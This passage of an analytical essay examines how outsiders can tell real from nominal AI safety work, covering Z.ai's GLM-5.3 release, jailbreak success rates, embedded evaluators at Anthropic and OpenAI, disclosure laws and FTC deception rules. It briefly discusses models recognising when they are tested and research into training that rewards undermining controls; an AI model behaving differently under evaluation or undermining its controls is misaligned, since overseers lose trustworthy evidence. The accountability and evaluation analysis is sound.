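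Z.ai's description of how GLM-5.3 learned to hack also needs a careful reading, because it could suggest that nobody had trained the model to do so. Under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability", Z.ai wrote that the ability developed faster than it expected. Axios reports that Z.ai let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reconciles the two accounts by explaining that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. That side effect is plausible, and it means that the danger came partly from Z.ai's choice of training tasks, since GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and all the gains came from later training.

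It is less clear who tested the safeguards. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), which uses Z.ai's former name, lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities among the company's partners, along with security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. It describes their work as intensive red-teaming, but the results it gives are 2,436 vulnerabilities that the model helped find in 269 software projects. Fixing those flaws protects people, but finding them shows only that the model can find bugs, not whether it refuses to help attackers. Z.ai had also announced these results at the launch, before the two extra weeks began.

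During those weeks, Z.ai continued its evaluation with selected security partners. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's description of a "comprehensive" safety evaluation but gives no results. Publishing one table of refusal rates from the start and end of the two weeks would have shown what the delay accomplished.

Nothing public shows that a bad result could have stopped the release. Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the launch, before it had finished testing, and released the weights exactly 14 days later. A company that had already decided to go ahead would do this, but so would one that planned two weeks of tests and whose model passed. A published threshold would have let outsiders tell which had happened.

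Z.ai also gave up less through the delay than it would have through a full postponement, because customers could already use GLM-5.3 through its subscriptions and paid online service. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company initially limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. This was a real restriction while Z.ai controlled the only copy. Once the weights were public, nobody needed verification, and Axios notes that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people used or modified the model. Hugging Face has since recorded more than 410,000 downloads in one month.

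Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but it wrote a new licence for GLM-5.3 that attaches a condition to the weights. IT之家 reports that the licence requires a security review, but only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. The condition therefore covers a few giant cloud companies and leaves out the people most likely to misuse the model, who would ignore a licence anyway.

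A more charitable reading is that the delay was mainly meant to help defenders. It gave Z.ai's partners two weeks to find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool, which could reduce harm even if the model's refusals were weak. If that was the purpose, success should be measured by how many serious flaws software makers fixed before August 28, a number Z.ai and its partners could publish.

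The likelihood calculation can combine these pieces of evidence, again with illustrative numbers. Suppose someone starts with even odds that Z.ai is careful, and thinks a careful developer is twice as likely as a careless one to delay its weights for two weeks. The delay raises the chance that Z.ai is careful to 67%. A month later, Anthropic's researchers reported getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time with simple techniques. If a careless developer's model is three times as likely as a careful developer's to fail this badly, the chance falls to 40%. A reader who discounts the result because Anthropic competes with Z.ai might use a ratio of two instead of three, which would bring the chance back to 50%.

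So the public evidence does little to help an outsider tell real adoption from nominal adoption, though it makes clearer what to ask for. Repeating CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 on the downloaded GLM-5.3 would help more than most tests. The two models share a base model, so any difference in their behavior comes from Z.ai's later training or from how testers run them. The repeat would show whether Z.ai's new training against malicious tasks works on the agent tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused.

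### What good behaviour can't show

Even a model that passes every comparison may have come from a careless developer, partly because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently during it, but it makes a good result less reassuring. Testers can reduce the problem by basing their tasks on real work, including the clutter and dull detail that artificial tests often lack.

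Developers can also train their models on known tests. Training on published jailbreaks is reasonable because attackers use them too, but the model may learn to resist those jailbreaks and little else. An evaluator can check for this by writing new attacks of similar difficulty and comparing the results. If a model resists 95% of the published attacks and 50% of the new ones, its score on the published attacks mostly reflects familiarity with them. Evaluators can avoid the problem by keeping their test questions private, as Gray Swan does.

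Followers present a further difficulty because their models may learn refusals from another developer's model. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training its models on the outputs of American ones, according to Particle.news' *Zhipu Releases Open-Source GLM-5*. The accusation doesn't concern refusals in particular, but a developer that collects another model's answers will also collect its refusals unless it removes them. Its own model could then decline dangerous requests politely and consistently, even though the developer had never gathered a comparison about harm or decided what its model should refuse.

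Where a model's refusals came from matters more for predicting how safe the developer's models will be later than for a user who only wants today's model to refuse. A team that copied its refusals from another company's model may not know which dangers they cover, and may not notice when further training weakens them. Its next model may also be much less safe if that company changes its policy or blocks the team's access. Shared oddities, such as refusing the same harmless question in nearly the same words, would hint at copying, though both models could have learned them from the same web pages.

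A model's bad behaviour is just as ambiguous. A developer may collect excellent data about harm, run every test it can think of, and still release a model that an inventive attacker quickly breaks. Outsiders would see the same failure from a company that had done nothing. To tell the two companies apart, they would need the training data, the internal test results and the messages in which people decided to release the model.

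## What can inspectors, whistleblowers and the law establish that outside tests cannot?

A developer's records could settle much that outsiders can only infer from a model's behaviour. Training code and logs show whether the developer used the technique it names. The comparisons in its training set show what the developer used the technique for, and an inspector can estimate the share that concern harm from a random sample. If the share is 2% of a million comparisons, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 that concern harm, and the estimate will have a margin of error just under one percentage point. The inspector has to draw the sample, because a company asked for examples will probably send its best ones.

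Dated test logs show whether the developer tested the version it released, and whether it did so before release. Emails, meeting notes and later versions of the model show who saw the results and what they did about them. But if no test went badly, even complete records can't show whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model can't catch failures that happen earlier in development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. These tests also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every internal use of a model.

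Unpublished material can also expose smaller errors. METR used such material in its review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

### Evaluators inside the leading companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

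METR's six-person team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices and has access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is only partly apt, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. METR can, however, publish its findings, which bank examiners usually keep confidential.

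METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows roughly what such work involves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

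Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and trade committee, has since asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. His reply is strong, because showing a document to a committee in confidence is quite different from publishing it.

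OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments deal more directly with how a developer trained and tested a model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining the controls on them. OpenAI has agreed to give the team relevant training data, unreleased models and records of changes to the training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.

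Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks from early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

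Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, has a different role. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

The rules on talking to employees matter most when assessors are trying to find out whether a test result changed a decision. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that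 none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can also disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Still, an evaluator who can read the training data but not the messages can find a gap of purpose more easily than a gap of consequence.

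### Has any follower accepted inspection?

Outside the three leaders, Meta has come closest to being inspected. It joined them in METR's assessment of February and March 2026, for which each company shared its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but the list doesn't include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

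Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but the developer's training data and release decisions stay private. An inspection of that data and those decisions could be much smaller than METR's work at Anthropic. Two people could sample the training comparisons, check the dates of the safety tests and interview whoever approved the release. This would probably take days, and would reveal little that a competitor could use. A follower that wanted to prove it had trained its model carefully could offer such an inspection without waiting for a law.

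### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

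Financial conflicts of interest are less of a problem for METR. It is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use large amounts of free computing from AI companies. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either.

But an evaluator that takes no money still needs to be invited back. METR acknowledged this in its report on the early 2026 pilot. It let companies withdraw silently before they approved the use of their information, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Leaving out a weak claim is reasonable, but because companies could withdraw silently, readers can't know whether one with worse results dropped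 out.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the terms of an audit can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that normally chose and paid the firms auditing their pollution. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

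The experiment changed several things at once, and measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI company's safety work, but the result still suggests that developers should not choose their own inspectors. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

METR's published disagreements with Anthropic show that an evaluator can criticise the developer that invited it. Such criticism deserves more weight than praise from the same evaluator, because the evaluator could lose its next invitation by criticising.

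### What the disclosure laws require

A law can require disclosure from companies that would never invite an evaluator. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the code of practice gives them one way to comply.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
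|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Large developers, with thresholds similar to California's | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
| Disclosure | Public safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; serious incidents reported to the state, usually within 15 days | Public safety framework; serious incidents reported to the state within 72 hours | Technical documents for regulators; code signatories also submit safety frameworks and model reports |
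| Penalties, including for false statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to regulators |
| Foreign developers | No exemption | No exemption | Covered if they place a model on the EU market |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | No exemption | Open-source models escape some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |

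SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misdescribing how they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Large developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. They can redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

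SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly, to cover events such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. A false claim that human feedback stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm would generally fall outside that definition. The law also does not require a developer to reveal how many of its training comparisons concerned harm.

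Many followers may fall outside it as well. Training a model takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, the word or fragment of a word that the model processes. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its model of December 2024, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

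That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the European one. The estimate leaves out later training, and newer models may have used much more compute. But a law that identifies dangerous models by their training compute will tend to miss followers that need less of it. California would also find it hard to fine a foreign company with no office or assets in the state, even if the company met both thresholds.

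The EU's rules come closest to providing the facts an inspector would want. The AI Act requires developers to document the origin, selection and main characteristics of their training data. For models with systemic risk, they must also document their test results and their alignment and fine-tuning measures. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate such a model and can demand access to its source code. Since August 2026, it has also been able to impose fines. Mistral signed all of the EU's voluntary code of practice, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

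Most of this documentation goes to regulators, not the public. A European official may therefore be able to establish that a company did its safety training in name only, while a customer still sees only the model card.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which California and New York do not. An auditor could compare a developer's records with the promises in its safety framework and detect a promised test that never took place. How useful these audits are will depend on who selects the auditor and what the developer promises. A developer that promises only "appropriate testing" could pass an honest audit after doing very little.

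### What employees can reveal

Employees sometimes know firsthand what an inspector would have to reconstruct. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams but said it had not cut corners.

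No outsider could have learned this by testing GPT-4o. The account is direct evidence about whether a bad result could have affected the date, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have ignored one.

Employees may keep what they know private for fear of losing money or their careers. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

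SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A marketing employee who discovers that an advertised safety technique used no safety data isn't covered by SB 53, but may be protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected illegal conduct. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but the EU and California protections do little for engineers in China.

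An employee may see only part of a decision, or may have a grievance, so investigators can use the employee's account to decide which records to demand. A claim that executives ignored a failed test on a particular day is much easier to check than a general complaint about culture.

### Is "trained with RLHF for safety" deceptive?

Consumer protection law applies to companies of any size, however much computing power they used. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal ban on deceptive practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone, so it can avoid the hardest part of the argument about nominal adoption, which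 is establishing motive.

Suppose a company's product page reads, "Our model is trained with RLHF for safety." The company has expressly claimed that it used RLHF and that safety was one purpose. Many readers would also infer that the training made the model safer and that the company had some basis for thinking so. FTC policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the cost of testing and the harm a false claim could do.

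A true statement about an ingredient can be deceptive because of the benefit it implies. Kraft advertised that its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk each. Each slice did take that much milk to make, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. In 1992, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertisements misled people about how much calcium they were getting. A developer's statement that it uses RLHF could mislead in the same way, since readers care about RLHF because of what it is supposed to do.

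The FTC has also challenged claims about AI training. In 2025, it alleged that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, said the tool was built from a wide range of material when the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Workado also advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose content found 53%. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

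Whether the RLHF sentence misleads a reasonable consumer depends on the audience. Under its policy, the FTC judges a statement aimed at specialists by what those specialists know, and an engineer reading a model card may understand that RLHF doesn't guarantee safety. A parent choosing a homework tutor probably doesn't know that a company can use RLHF without training for safety. A survey could compare what customers think the company tested when they read the sentence with and without "for safety". The claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of customers.

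The FTC would have some help in showing that the claim matters to purchases, because its policy is to presume that express claims and claims about safety are material. A developer could try to rebut the presumption with evidence that buyers choose models on price and speed. The FTC could answer that the developer put the sentence on a sales page to persuade buyers, and that the European Parliament's archivists relied on a similar description.

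The FTC's case would be strong against a company whose comparisons contained nothing about harm, because "for safety" would then be false. It would be weaker but still plausible against a company that had some relevant data but never tested the result. A company that trained on good data and ran sensible tests would have a good defence even if attackers later broke its model, since "trained for safety" isn't a promise that nobody can misuse it. If the company had written only "trained with RLHF" on the page, the FTC would have to show that the rest of the page amounted to a safety claim.

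Even a successful case might cost the company little. The FTC usually can't obtain civil penalties for a first deceptive statement of this kind, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting refunds for consumers directly from a court. The FTC can order the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation under their own laws. American law also covers foreign companies whose deception causes foreseeable harm in the United States, but a fine may be hard to collect from a company with no assets there.

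### The current cases

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its safety statements, the Associated Press reported. The allegations are untested, and a complaint doesn't establish that any statement was false or that customers relied on it.

The FTC confirmed the same month that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. Such an investigation establishes even less than a lawsuit, because the FTC can close it without accusing anyone.

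These cases could still produce better evidence than the embedded evaluators can publish. Investigators and opposing lawyers can force a company to hand over messages and executives to answer questions under oath, and they don't need OpenAI to approve a list of employees first. The public may see only part of what they find, because courts can seal commercial secrets and many cases end in settlements.

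The defendants and targets here are leading developers, so the outcome will provide little direct evidence about followers. But followers could learn from it how specific a safety statement must be before a court will hold a company to it.

### Could penalties teach companies to say less?

Penalties for misleading claims can make the figures that developers publish more informative. Suppose that publishing a model's refusal rate brings a developer $2 million in extra business, and that a ruling that the figure was misleading would cost it $30 million. A developer that tested carefully has a 2% chance of such a ruling, so its expected cost is $0.6 million and it publishes. A developer that guessed has a 20% chance, so its expected cost is $6 million and it doesn't publish.

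Suppose that courts also punish honest mistakes, which raises the careful developer's chance of losing to 10%. Its expected cost becomes $3 million, and it stops publishing too. Both companies may then say only "we trained with RLHF", which is vague enough to carry little risk, and outsiders would know less than they did before anyone enforced the law.

Companies that make environmental claims may already be doing something similar, which critics call "greenhushing". In a 2022 survey by South Pole, a climate consultancy that sells services to such companies, about a quarter of the companies that had set science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. Fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason.

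SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this risk. It protects a developer whose careful test missed something, but it should not protect one that never ran the test. Regulators can also make vague claims less attractive by requesting test results for a claim like "trained for safety", just as they would for a published refusal rate.

Disclosure laws address silence more directly because they require covered developers to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. A follower below the thresholds has no such duty. If it makes no safety claims, the FTC has no statement to challenge, and customers have to decide how to interpret its silence.
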